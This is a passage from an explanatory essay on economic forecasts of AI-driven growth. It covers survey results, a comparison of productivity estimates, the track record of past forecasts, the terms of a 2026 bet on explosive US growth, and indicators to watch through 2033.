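On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, so their low growth forecasts do not come from expecting AI to stall. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

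The forecast of 4% is surprising because, in the rapid scenario, AI and robots could do most of the work in the economy. In the models of Trammell and Korinek and of Epoch AI, growth would be several times higher once businesses were using such machines widely. Respondents were told to consider that regulation, social norms and technical problems might delay adoption, and the economists mentioned past delays of that kind. Such delays can explain a low figure for 2030, but they are a less convincing reason to expect such modest growth in 2050, twenty years after machines could do the work. Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both built models in which growth explodes, co-wrote the survey, so the low forecast is unlikely to result from its designers disliking those models.

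Small differences in assumptions can produce big gaps between forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu with joint estimates by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The estimates use the same formula, which multiplies four numbers.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
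| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Rise in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

None of the four numbers differs by more than a factor of three, but together they make a tenfold difference. The formula counts only savings on existing work and leaves out feedback loops, so it cannot show whether growth will become explosive. But researchers can measure all four numbers as companies adopt AI, and settle at least this argument within a few years.

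More recent forecasts have not changed much. In October 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with Karger, reported that about 80% of each group it asked expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the institute's analysts gave several reasons growth could stay modest, including shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity.

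### How good have past forecasts been?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The economist Bryan Caplan bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that AI would not soon get top marks in his exams, and concedes in *Explosive Growth Bet* that he will probably lose.

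Predictions of a surge in growth have a much worse record. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, for example, is already well above actual growth. In 1965 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can "in our time", which was decades too early. But he also predicted that they would bring "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity", and that has held for sixty years.

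The two records are evidence about different questions. The capability record is a good reason to take the survey's rapid scenario more seriously than most respondents did. It is weak evidence of how much growth that scenario would bring, because no economy has yet had AI of that kind. Nordhaus thought Simon's two predictions were inconsistent, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything a person can.

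### The growth bet

Some of the people who disagree about this made a bet in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. One side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this happening, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Ben Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against it.

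The odds of four to one mean that the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. The rules close several loopholes:

- Growth counts from the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a deep recession cannot win the bet.
- Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.
- If the first figure for a quarter falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the third official estimate decides.
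- The stakes rise with consumer prices.

By November others seem to have joined. EconoTimes, relying on a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast side and Robin Hanson on the other. It gives Moll's possible loss as $80,000. Hanson thinks automated factories could one day double the economy every month, so his disagreement with MacAskill must be mainly about timing.

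The threshold is half of what explosive growth requires, but it is still very hard to reach. The United States last grew that fast between 1941 and 1943, when war production put millions of unemployed people to work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total output grows by 15.4% in the year to the start of 2030. After adjusting for population growth, that is about 15% per person, so close to the threshold that the third estimate would be needed to tell whether growth had reached it.

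The odds are a rough guide to what the two sides believe. An extra $40,000 is worth less if everyone is suddenly much richer, so someone who takes the fast side for personal gain should want better odds than their beliefs imply. This reasoning, which also applies to interest rates, is weaker for MacAskill because his winnings would go to charity. The bettors are also very few and self-selected.

### What to look for by 2028 and 2033

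American growth would have to rise about sixfold in seven years for the fast side to win. If it started at 2.5% now and rose by the same proportion every year, it would follow this path.

| End of | Growth on a smooth path to 15% |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5% |
| 2028 | 4.2% |
| 2030 | 7.0% |
| 2031 | 9.0% |
| 2033 | 15% |

Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4–5%, so GDP could look the same in 2028 whichever side is right. The two paths will not clearly differ until around 2030, and other measures will be more useful before then. The thresholds below are judgements, set well outside the recent range.

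| By the end of 2028 | Favours very fast growth | Favours ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Grows by more than 4% a year for two years | Stays near 2% |
| Industries most exposed to AI | Pull away from the rest in productivity | Keep the same lead as before |
| Labour share in business | Falls by more than two points a year, to below 49% | Stays above 51% |
| AI investment | Keeps rising, and earns enough to pay for itself | Levels off or falls, taking growth down with it |
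| Robots | Factories buy humanoids in large numbers for routine work | Buyers still want them mainly for research and publicity |
| Real interest rates | Rise by several points with no other obvious cause | Stay within their historical range |

Evidence about robots is probably the most important for judging whether growth would outlast a temporary surge, because sustained growth needs machines that also do physical work. American manufacturing productivity has hardly changed since 2019, so a clear rise would be significant.

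The bet will have a winner by 2033, but the larger question may still be open. Slow growth until then would be strong evidence against forecasts of an explosion within a decade, but much weaker evidence against forecasts of a slower one, since the explosion takes forty years even in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. However, if AI could do nearly all work by 2033 and growth were still 3%, that would be strong evidence against the models that predict an explosion, because their predictions would have failed under the conditions they were built to describe.

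One year of 15% growth could come from a level effect, a one-time rise in output such as AI taking over most office work within a decade. To demonstrate a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate, growth would have to stay high after that work was automated, with the labour share still falling and machines building a growing share of mines, power stations and factories.

An older bet handles some of this better. Barnett has bet Ted Sanders that before 2043 either world output or world energy consumption will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30%. Because energy consumption also counts, an industrial explosion could settle the bet even if it didn't show up in GDP.
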